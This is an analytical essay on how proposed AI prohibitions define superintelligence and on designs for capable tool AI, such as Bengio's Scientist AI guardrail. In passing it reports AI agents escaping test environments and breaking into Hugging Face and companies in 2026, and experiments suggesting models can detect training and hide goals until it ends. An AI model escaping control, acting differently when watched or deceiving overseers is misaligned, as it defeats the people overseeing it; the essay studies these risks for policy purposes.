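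ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft of the British bill, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by comparison with human performance. The definition covers AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI with the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition has a legal advantage, because courts have some experience of judging harm to national security and almost none of judging cognition. But it might also cover a program that could only disable military networks, which few people would call superintelligent.

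Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a different definition, in an amendment to another British bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment defines a superintelligent system as one that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight *and* upend international stability. A system that could defeat the police but not disturb other countries might therefore be superintelligent under the first bill but not under the amendment. The government has not settled on a definition. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote of "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both AGI and superintelligence.

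### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's test uses the three properties from which he builds his definition of AGI. His essay gives a threshold and examples for each:

- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, does not.
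- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, does not.
- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies, as does OpenAI's o3, but GPT-4 does not.

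The rules become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Many of these rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
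| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, proof of controllability, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Any system above the compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

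*Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, places Tool AI outside the overlap of all three properties. Aguirre's examples of the least worrying systems, which have only one of the properties, are an auction-bidding bot, a small language model, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He accepts that systems with two are riskier and need a lot of management. He also notes that a tool isn't automatically safe, giving the chainsaw as an example.

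The table prohibits a system with all three properties only if it also exceeds the compute cap. Aguirre relies instead on the guarantee, along with heavy legal liability, to keep companies from building AGI. The guarantee consists of an estimated probability of failure and a justification for the estimate, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. No developer can currently offer that for a powerful agent built on a neural network, so the requirement effectively bans such agents until someone can meet it. This is clever because regulators wouldn't have to agree on exactly when AGI had arrived.

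However, they would have to agree on what counts as "strong", and that part of the test has quickly become dated. In early 2025 Aguirre knew of no system that met his definition of full AGI, but o3 had already passed his much lower threshold for strong intelligence. An agent based on a better model than o3 has all three strong properties without being full AGI, so the strictest tier now covers products that people use every day.

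Aguirre concedes that pushing one of the properties very hard usually increases the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. The loop that turns a chatbot into an agent is ordinary software. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse to connect the model to such a loop. But if anyone can download the weights, the model should probably count as autonomous from the start, because someone will build the loop within days.

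### The conditions in *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's plan has four conditions for AI during the 20-year prohibition. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, lists the main rules that would enforce them:

- **AI must not improve AI.** The plan prohibits developing or using AI that improves other AI at machine speed.
- **AI must not be able to escape.** Nobody may build AI that is capable of breaking out of its environment.
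- **AI must be bounded and predictable.** A developer needs a valid justification that a system is safe before deploying it.
- **Large or very general AI needs a licence.** There are separate licences for training, for computing power and for applications, so that governments can limit how generally intelligent AI becomes.

Whether the rule on escape would prohibit an AI depends on the test environment as well as on the AI itself. Anthropic's models reached real companies in 2026 partly because somebody had left a test connected to the internet. A regulator would have to specify a standard environment, how many attempts to allow, and how much help the AI could get from other agents. Even so, the agents in the Hugging Face case would probably fail any sensible version of the test.

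Boundedness is harder to define. A protein-structure predictor is bounded in an obvious sense, because it returns a structure whatever the user enters. A chatbot can return almost any text, and its developers keep discovering things it can do. If regulators demanded a complete list of a system's abilities, no general-purpose model would qualify, but nearly all of them would if regulators accepted a company's assurance that its tests had gone well.

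Wood thinks the list is as good a starting point as any he has seen. But new abilities sometimes emerge from changes that seemed harmless, so a list of forbidden traits can miss something. He would therefore include in the agreement an option to move to a much broader pause, on all improvements to the underlying AI platforms, if the science of predicting AI makes poor progress.

The term "found systems" caused the sharpest dispute about the plan. A found system is AI that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, as when training adjusts a network's weights, rather than AI that a person writes as code. ControlAI used the term to narrow the ban on AI improving AI. In the comments on the post that announced *A Narrow Path*, one reader complained that this ban would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The reply on behalf of the plan was that the definition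 limited the ban to a very small subset of AI activities and left most innocuous software alone. The next question was whether the definition wouldn't cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT.

The term "found systems" would cover ChatGPT, spam filters, and arguably even a straight line that a statistician fits to a set of points. But the rule restricts what people do with found systems and doesn't outlaw the systems themselves. Somebody could still use ChatGPT to write a letter, though not to improve the next ChatGPT. The term is also easier to apply than most in this field, because people can usually settle whether a person wrote a program or an optimisation process produced it.

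The burden falls on AI developers, and it is larger than the reply suggested. They commonly train a chatbot using a second model that has learnt from human ratings to score the chatbot's answers, which means one found system is improving another. They also use small trained models to filter the data for larger ones. ControlAI's British bill would require automated screening of training data to remove material that teaches dangerous skills, and developers would probably do much of this with found systems. Perhaps making a model safer doesn't count as improving it, or perhaps the words "at machine speed" permit these methods. A usable rule would have to settle both points.

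### Banning the work

The British bill drops the term and bans automated AI research directly. It calls such research an "accelerant", one of several precursors to superintelligence that it would restrict. The ban covers efforts to let AI carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", including designing training methods, generating data or designing chips. An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

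Suppose an engineer asks an agent on Friday to make training 10% cheaper. Over the weekend, the agent invents and runs 300 experiments and adopts the best method. That would be illegal because nobody approved the methods before the agent used them. If the agent instead proposes the 300 experiments on Friday and the engineer approves the list that day, the work is probably legal, even though the result on Monday is the same.

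The approval is useful only if the engineer understands the list. Elsewhere, ControlAI's draft bill treats human involvement as no involvement if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but it applies this rule to dangerous skills and not to automated research. Extending the rule to automated research would close an obvious loophole, although a court would still have to decide how much an engineer needs to understand.

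A ban of this kind conflicts with how laboratories now work. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that leading American developers would automate large parts of their research and engineering during the year. It expected their effective workforces to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that the change is well under way. Companies would lose a real advantage if a person had to approve each stage, so they would resist the ban.

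The proposers can reply that this is the purpose of the rule. They see AI that designs better AI as the most direct route to a superintelligence that nobody planned in detail, so a rule that left current practice alone would achieve very little. That seems right to the extent that one accepts their view of the danger. But because the rule would restrict current practice, ControlAI can no longer present it as a small restriction on an unusual activity, as it could in 2024.

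The bill treats improvements in four skills as another sign of approaching superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A skill counts if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Anyone whose work is designed to materially improve such a skill would commit an offence. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it meaningful.

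These definitions cover some everyday software. A profitable trading bot acquires money by itself, and enough of it to buy services, so a bank that improved its bot might count as facilitating superintelligence. Under ControlAI's proposal, ministers would define each skill in regulations, and a skill is supposed to indicate that superintelligence is near. The regulations would therefore probably not cover the bank, but ministers would be deciding what is prohibited after Parliament had voted.

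Programming is a harder case because much of what makes a model good at it also makes the model good at finding security holes, and it is not clear how a developer could train one skill without the other. The bill requires ministers to write rules for such spillovers. Depending on those rules, it could leave coding agents unaffected or stop most further progress in them.

MIRI relies most heavily on activities to draw the line. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could use this definition as a test, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to. Instead, if a developer trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission,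 the parties will assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. The draft takes this approach because no one knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence.

The treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including later fine-tuning. Its executive council could exempt projects such as medical technology and self-driving cars by a two-thirds vote. To back up the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that remain legal.

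But the treaty's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts. It also appears to leave out the software that turns a model into an agent. Developers might therefore be able to make an old model much more capable without a training run.

### Four systems under five tests

The table applies the tests to a predictor of protein structures, a leading chatbot without tools, a coding agent of late 2026 and a system that proves major theorems. The last kind already exists. Clark reports that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence has proved a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Its research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. A verdict is "absurd" if hardly anyone on either side of the debate could want it.

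| Test | Protein-structure predictor | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's three properties | Permitted, with one property. **Clear** | Permitted with registration and audits. **Disputed**, because a loop would add autonomy | Barred unless the developer can guarantee safety. **Clear** | Permitted if it does only mathematics, barred if it is a general agent. **Disputed** |
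| *A Narrow Path* | Permitted. **Clear** | Permitted with a licence if it counts as bounded. **Disputed** | Prohibited if it can escape or improves AI. **Clear** for the agents in the Hugging Face case | Permitted unless it improves AI. **Disputed** if it runs on a general model |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Permitted, because it covers one domain. **Clear** | Permanently banned on a literal reading. **Absurd** | Banned on a literal reading. **Disputed** | Permitted if narrow, banned if it runs on a general model. **Disputed** |
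| UK bill | Permitted. **Clear** | Permitted, with precautions in training. **Clear** | Legal for ordinary programming, illegal for autonomous AI research. **Disputed** whether training a better one is legal | Permitted. **Clear**, unless its work advances AI or hacking |
| MIRI draft treaty | Permitted, but the largest would need an exemption. **Absurd** for those | Existing ones permitted, larger new training runs banned. **Clear** | Existing ones permitted, even if they have escaped before. **Absurd** | Existing ones permitted, large new ones need an exemption. **Clear** |

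Almost all the proposals would permit the protein predictor, which supports the claim that a prohibition would spare medical research. The exception is the treaty, because it counts the operations used in training. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have required a diplomatic vote on it. Such votes might be easy to win, but a biology lab would have to wait for one.

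The tests disagree most about general-purpose systems because these have no fixed use. The same coding agent can repair a shop's website or run experiments on its own successor. Only the British bill and *A Narrow Path* take much account of the difference between such uses, and both depend on someone monitoring how people use the agent after its release.

MIRI's rules are the easiest to apply, but they depend more on a system's history than on its behaviour. The model that broke into Hugging Face could stay in service as long as OpenAI had finished training it before the treaty took effect, while a new model of the same size would be illegal even if it behaved better. Scher and colleagues deliberately accept something like this. They want to preserve the use of current AI, whose dangers people have at least begun to see, and prevent the next step because nobody knows what dangers it would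 bring. National regulators could still withdraw a model that had misbehaved.

Theorem provers need more careful treatment than they get in most of these definitions. Aguirre hopes that AI will help engineers prove mathematically that a complex system has certain properties, such as an off switch that always works. Engineers can already do this for short programs, but not for anything like a modern AI model. A rule that banned every strong theorem prover because of the general model inside it would remove one of the few tools that might produce the guarantees he asks for.

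## Building capable AI that remains a tool

A legal definition of permitted AI is useful only if somebody can build valuable systems that meet it. Researchers proposed such systems well before ChatGPT, and critics were already objecting that they would not stay tools for long.

### A tool that reports its options

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that it assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as an example of the alternative, a tool. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

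According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose the tool version. Karnofsky expected this to be the normal way to build even AGI, since nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool.

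*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with a system that must prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would only list both, and anyone reading the list would reject the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky the same year. He thought most of the difficulty lay in the seemingly simple step of reporting a plan. A hard problem has far too many possible plans for a program to score them all, so the program has to invent good ones, which may take original research. The user may be unable to judge the result. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, no biologist can confirm this by reading the sequence.

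Programmers could have the system choose explanations that people understand and believe, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, so the forecast was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

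The objection about judging plans is strong, but more so for some plans than others. Biologists can test a protein in a dish before they give it to anyone, but nobody can run a comparable test on a plan for an economy. The example of the patient also assumes that the system selects answers by what they will make people do. Google Maps doesn't select answers this way, and later designs are attempts to find out whether anyone can build a far more capable system that doesn't either.

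### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability does not have to come from a single system. People develop AI by defining a task, collecting data, training a model and testing it. The product is a service that delivers a particular result with limited resources and time. As AI took over more steps of this process, Drexler expected a growing range of such services, including the service of developing new ones. Together they could do whatever an AGI could do, although none would be a general agent with long-term goals.

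Suppose a city wants a bridge. One AI service drafts designs, another calculates the loads, and a third, from a different developer, looks for ways the bridge could fail. Each finishes its job and keeps no memory of it. The engineers compare the results and choose a design. A flaw would have to get past a checker that was trained on different data and had no goal that depended on the design being approved.

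In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre similarly proposes combining AI with ordinary software in composite systems whose workings people can follow. Some of the parts might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both very general and very capable.

Since 2019, the industry has mostly moved towards general models instead. Companies used to train separate models to translate, summarise and classify text, and a single general model now does all of these better than most of the specialised models did. One reason is that a single network can learn which details matter later, while separate services lose information at every handover. Drexler was more accurate about AI development, which AI has increasingly automated. But his design includes a service that develops new services. This is automated AI research, which ControlAI's British bill would make a crime.

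Drexler's design also depends on keeping the services apart, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents in the Hugging Face case. Most of those agents were copies of one model. Drexler warned against this arrangement, but it is the cheapest for a company to run.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build capable AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI threatens human control only if it combines intelligence with goals and the means to affect the world. The paper's proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities.

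The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to work out how likely an answer is. The world model starts with a weight for each theory *T*, called its prior. Shorter theories get more weight, and every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves it, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The data *D* then change the weights according to Bayes' rule:

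P(*T* | *D*) = P(*T*) × P(*D* | *T*) ÷ P(*D*)

Here P(*D* | *T*) is the probability of seeing these data if the theory is true. Dividing by P(*D*), the sum of the same products for all the theories, makes the new weights add up to one. The result is called the posterior. To answer a question *X*, the inference machine asks how probable the answer *Y* is under each theory, and takes the average according to the weights:

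P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = sum over all *T* of P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

Ordinary training often produces a model that relies on just one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If another explanation predicts a disaster, the model's answer may not reflect that risk. Averaging the predictions of the different explanations, weighted by how plausible each one is, keeps the risk in the answer.

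The same calculation can check an agent's actions. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. If the estimate is above a limit people have set, ordinary software blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues call this use a guardrail.

### A small case

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital asks to install a software update on the machines that control the drug pumps. Harm here means that a pump stops. Twenty other hospitals have installed the update, and no pump has stopped. Three theories are being considered.

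| Theory | Chance that one installation stops a pump | Weight before the data | Chance of 20 safe installations | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update is sound | 1% | 70% | 82% | 95.9% |
| It clashes with some pumps | 10% | 20% | 12% | 4.1% |
| It is badly broken | 50% | 10% | 0.0001% | Almost 0 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For the sound update, 0.70 × 0.82 is about 0.573. For the clash, 0.20 × 0.12 is about 0.024. The sound update makes up 95.9% of their sum, 0.597. The averaged probability of harm is 0.959 × 1% + 0.041 × 10%, or about 1.4%. This is below the 2% limit, so the guardrail lets the agent go ahead.

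But if the clash is real, the true risk is 10%, five times the limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' views, the wrong ones can outweigh the right one. A more cautious guardrail discards very implausible theories and uses the highest risk estimate among the rest. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. With α at 0.5%, the guardrail keeps the clash theory, estimates the risk at 10%, and blocks the update.

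This rule guarantees at least a 95% probability that the true risk stays at or below the estimate, as long as α is less than 5% of the true theory's starting weight. If the clash theory is true, α must be below 1%, because that theory started at 20%. If α were 10%, the clash theory would drop out and the estimate would fall to 1%, which is lower than the plain average. The guarantee also fails if the true theory is not on the list. It is easy to list three theories about a pump, but harder to list a theory of everything that might follow from an agent's email. A real system would also have to approximate all these calculations with a neural network.

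### Keeping goals out of the predictor

A system that only gives probabilities could still have goals and bias its answers to serve them. The Scientist AI design has several defences against this.

The first concerns the data. A language model learns to imitate what people write, including what they write when they lie, flatter or bargain for their lives. The Scientist AI would instead record a sentence from the internet as a claim that somebody made at a certain time and place. It would treat whether the claim is true and why the person made it as separate questions. The system could then learn how people lie without learning to imitate them.

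The Scientist AI's training would also ignore the consequences of its answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what happens after it answers, such as a user pressing a thumbs-up button, so a model can do well by influencing the user. The Scientist AI would learn only by explaining a fixed set of data, so it would get no reward for frightening Yudkowsky's patient. It would also start afresh with each question, which would prevent it from carrying a plan from one to the next.

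Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict, even if nobody intends it. A prediction that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, while a prediction that the bank is safe can keep customers calm. Either prediction would be accurate if published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if somebody deleted its answer before anyone read it. The system then no longer has two accurate answers to choose between, but its forecast describes a slightly different world from the one in which people read it.

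### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero had $40 million from philanthropic backers and that the system was still under construction. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had been "desperate" about the risks three years earlier but was now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals.

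The most direct measurements come from a toy experiment in the 2024 paper. An agent plays a machine with ten levers, whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. There are therefore 1,024 possible theories of the machine, and each reward is evidence about which is true. If a reward is too large, the machine explodes and the game ends. This imitates a business in which the most profitable action is also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 rounds for each setting.

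The guardrail that used the plain average had no explosions under a strict risk limit but many under looser ones. The careful rule's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned very little. When α was close to one, it rejected almost nothing. In between, the careful rule had no consistent advantage over the average. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory did badly when the limit was 10% per action, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

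In July 2026 LawZero released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which examines how likely training is to accidentally produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. To do serious damage from behind a guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of getting one is small.

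The probability of a disaster depends heavily on whether the system's errors are independent. As a crude example, suppose a disaster requires 20 particular wrong answers, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring. The probability of all 20 is one in 10^20 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if a single flaw in the system's picture of the world causes them all. The proof deals with this possibility by assuming limits on how far training can concentrate on dangerous predictors, and only experiments can show whether those limits hold for a real neural network. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed such experiments.

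The safety case also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and larger agents that contain the predictor. The whole argument relies on a step that separates claims from facts, but that step exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but by accuracy it means how closely the model approaches the ideal posterior. A company still wouldn't know whether a Scientist AI would be as useful as an ordinary model for the same money.

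Another experiment from LawZero used existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish a disturbance that developers use in training from one that sometimes occurs afterwards. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, and one with hidden goals could behave well until training ended.

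Bengio's 2025 paper proposes starting with a guardrail adapted from an existing model and building the full system from scratch later. The guardrail would be available sooner, but it would inherit whatever the existing model had learnt from imitating people, which is the problem the full design is supposed to avoid.

### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that his company would pursue what he called humanist superintelligence. He described it as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits, and tends to address one domain at a time. He rejected an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. His examples were medical superintelligence, AI that helps produce cheap clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone.

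One candidate for a capable AI that remains a tool is a medical program that Microsoft researchers described in June 2025. It directs a language model through a diagnosis as though a panel of doctors were discussing the case. The program chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, then gives a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right up to 85.5% of the time, while a group of practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, so the comparison overstates the program's advantage. Still, a system like this could be superhuman at diagnosis and only be able to give advice.

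A system that covers only one field would not be superintelligence by the usual definition. Much of Suleyman's programme is therefore further from what the bills would ban than its label suggests. The companion is a harder case, because helping with everything requires general abilities, and customers will want it to book things and send messages. Suleyman gave no technical method for keeping such a system within its limits. His proposal is best read as a non-binding statement of which products Microsoft intends to build.

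### From answers to actions

All these designs face the same difficulty, which is that a system that answers questions can supply the decisions for one that acts. Suppose somebody has a predictor with no goals and no memory. To turn it into an agent that sells a flat, they need only the same kind of loop that turns a chatbot into an agent:

1. Write down the goal, such as selling the flat for at least £300,000, and start a record of events.
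2. Ask the predictor what a skilled estate agent with this goal would do next, given the record.
3. Carry out the answer, for example by sending an email.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

The predictor itself still has no goal or memory, because the goal is in the question and the memory is in the record. But the combined system has both, and it will work through obstacles until it has sold the flat. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that users could create such a system on purpose or by accident. In Karnofsky's terms, the system is now instructed to carry out the best action rather than show it.

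An honest predictor can still be used to deceive. If it is used to predict what a ruthless negotiator would do next, an accurate answer should include the lies that negotiator would tell, which the program then sends. Bengio wants the predictor to model deceptive people, among other things, but the better it does this, the better the resulting agent can deceive.

Bengio proposes putting the guardrail inside the loop, between the second and third steps, and keeping the code for acting separate so that people can audit it. This would help a good deal, as long as the person who writes the loop wants a guardrail. The limit on risk must also be much stricter when an agent acts repeatedly. If an agent takes 50 actions and each carries an independent 2% risk, just within the hospital's limit, the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To keep the total below 1% over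 a thousand actions, the limit for each would have to be about 0.001%. Estimating a risk that small is far harder than telling 1% from 10%.

### Why developers would want agents

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and independent researcher, argued that tools would lose to agents even if everybody knew that tools were safer. He made two arguments, one economic and one about learning.

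The economic argument is that human decision-makers are slow and expensive, and they need sleep. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers already reallocate memory without human approval, and that factory robots move without a worker approving each movement. Branwen later added that the person may eventually contribute nothing. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but as the programs improved, the person's advice became worthless or harmful. A company that insists on human approval therefore makes slower decisions, and later worse ones, and loses customers to a rival that doesn't.

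Branwen also argued that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug becomes toxic. A learner that picks each dose to test can halve the range every time and needs about ten tests. One that receives results for random doses needs hundreds to get about as close. A system benefits in the same way from learning which calculations are worth making, which lines of thought to drop and when to check its work. Branwen concluded that systems trained to make such choices would outperform systems that passively fitted data.

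### How the predictions have fared

For a while after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Karnofsky seemed to have made the better prediction. The most general AI yet built answered questions and did nothing further until prompted. It had acquired most of its ability by predicting text, a very passive way to learn, and few people in the 2012 debate had expected so much general ability with so little agency. But the systems did not work as he had described. They had no separate step for scoring options, and nobody could inspect one to find out why it produced one answer rather than another.

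When developers added the loop, the gains were large. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Princeton researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 real problems from open-source software. The model solved 1.3% of them when it was given the relevant files and had to reply with a repair in one go, and 12.5% when it could open files, edit them and run tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its o1 model, which could reason at length but had no web access, got 9.9% right. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to browse, got 51.5%. GPT-4o with a browser got only 1.9%, so web access alone was not enough. This supports Branwen's point about learning, because the successful system had been trained to choose its own steps. However, the comparison favours agents because the test consists of the kind of task they are designed to do.

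In mathematics, by contrast, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. They wrote proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or other tools. A system that only answers questions can therefore do work that very few people can. But the developers trained these systems by reinforcement learning to search through long chains of reasoning, so the systems fit the part of Branwen's argument about choices inside the computer. They are tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they take no action outside the computer, but they are not the disinterested predictors Bengio has in mind.

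Adoption outside the AI companies was slower. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one area, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. In any single business function, such as marketing or finance, no more than about 10% had moved beyond experiments. Anthropic's data for the same year suggest a shift towards delegation. Businesses that built its model into their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of cases, compared with about half of conversations in its chat application. Not all of the business cases involved agents, but in most of them nobody discussed the work with the model while it was under way.

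By 2026 the developers had gone much further, running thousands of agents and using them to speed up AI research. Branwen was right that AI would develop in this direction and that knowledge of the danger would not stop it. After the 2026 break-ins, the companies involved tightened their controls but kept selling agents.

### Where tools can keep up

Defenders of tool AI can point to sciences in which the best system is narrow and only makes predictions. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Another is GenCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind described in December 2024. It calculates a range of possible forecasts for the next 15 days, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional system, from the European weather centre, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Pursuing a goal would not improve its forecasts. An agent that needed a protein structure or a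 forecast would do best to use one of these models.

That example also shows that agents add the ability to choose what to ask next. Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could help with this too, by estimating how much each possible experiment should reduce the uncertainty between competing theories and suggesting the most informative ones. Scientists would choose which to run and add the results to the data. If this works, it answers a large part of Branwen's argument about learning, because the system would get well-chosen data without choosing actions for itself. Bengio and colleagues would also use the guardrail on the suggestions, since an informative experiment can be dangerous.

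Requiring human approval slows short steps proportionally more than long ones. If a scientist needs an hour to approve each step, a one-minute change to a program takes 61 times as long, while a two-week experiment on living cells takes 0.3% longer. Zitnik (2026) draws a similar contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several biomedical AI systems, but the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Zitnik envisages AI continually reviewing the hypotheses while scientists choose the experiments.

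So tools should lose relatively little in medicine, the field behind most of the hopes for superintelligence. They may also lose little in mathematics, for the opposite reason. A program can try a million proofs at full speed and a simple checker can confirm the one that works, all inside a sealed computer. Bengio and colleagues would also accept some narrow agents, such as a self-driving car or a robot that runs a laboratory, if their knowledge and means of acting are limited to one job.

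AI tools are weakest in competitive work with many quick steps, such as programming, cyberdefence, financial trading and much of warfare. A bank whose staff approve every response to an intrusion will lose to an attacker whose agents don't wait for permission. Companies and governments have the most money to spend in these fields and the strongest reasons to remove human approval.

### Taking away the advantage

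In 2012, Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would not bother with a theory of friendly AI either, and that the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This comes close to the case for a prohibition, because if agents beat tools in a free market, keeping AI a tool requires restricting the market for agents.

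The economic half of Branwen's argument depends on competitors being free to remove people from decisions. An airline could save money by flying with one pilot, but none gains an advantage this way because regulators require two. A law could similarly require a person to approve certain purchases, software changes or medical decisions. The delay would affect every company under that law, so none would lose customers to another because of it. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that caps on compute would have a related effect. Developers could no longer win by building the largest model, so they would invest in making smaller ones better, more varied and more specialised. Aguirre expects that this would still be an enormous industry.

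He accepts slower medical progress, the drawback that concerns Bostrom, and would rather give existing biologists, chemists and physicists better tools and see how far they get. He argues that humanity can still build AGI later if it turns out to offer something that tools can't.

Legal limits work less well against the other half of Branwen's argument, because a law that makes every firm wait for approval can't make the approved tool as good as the forbidden agent. The wider that gap, the more a company stands to gain by cheating or by moving to a country without the law. Companies can also comply on paper by having someone approve requests without reviewing them. Aguirre's standard is higher. He wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system is doing and to make the key decisions themselves. This describes a tool well, but an inspector would find it difficult to measure.

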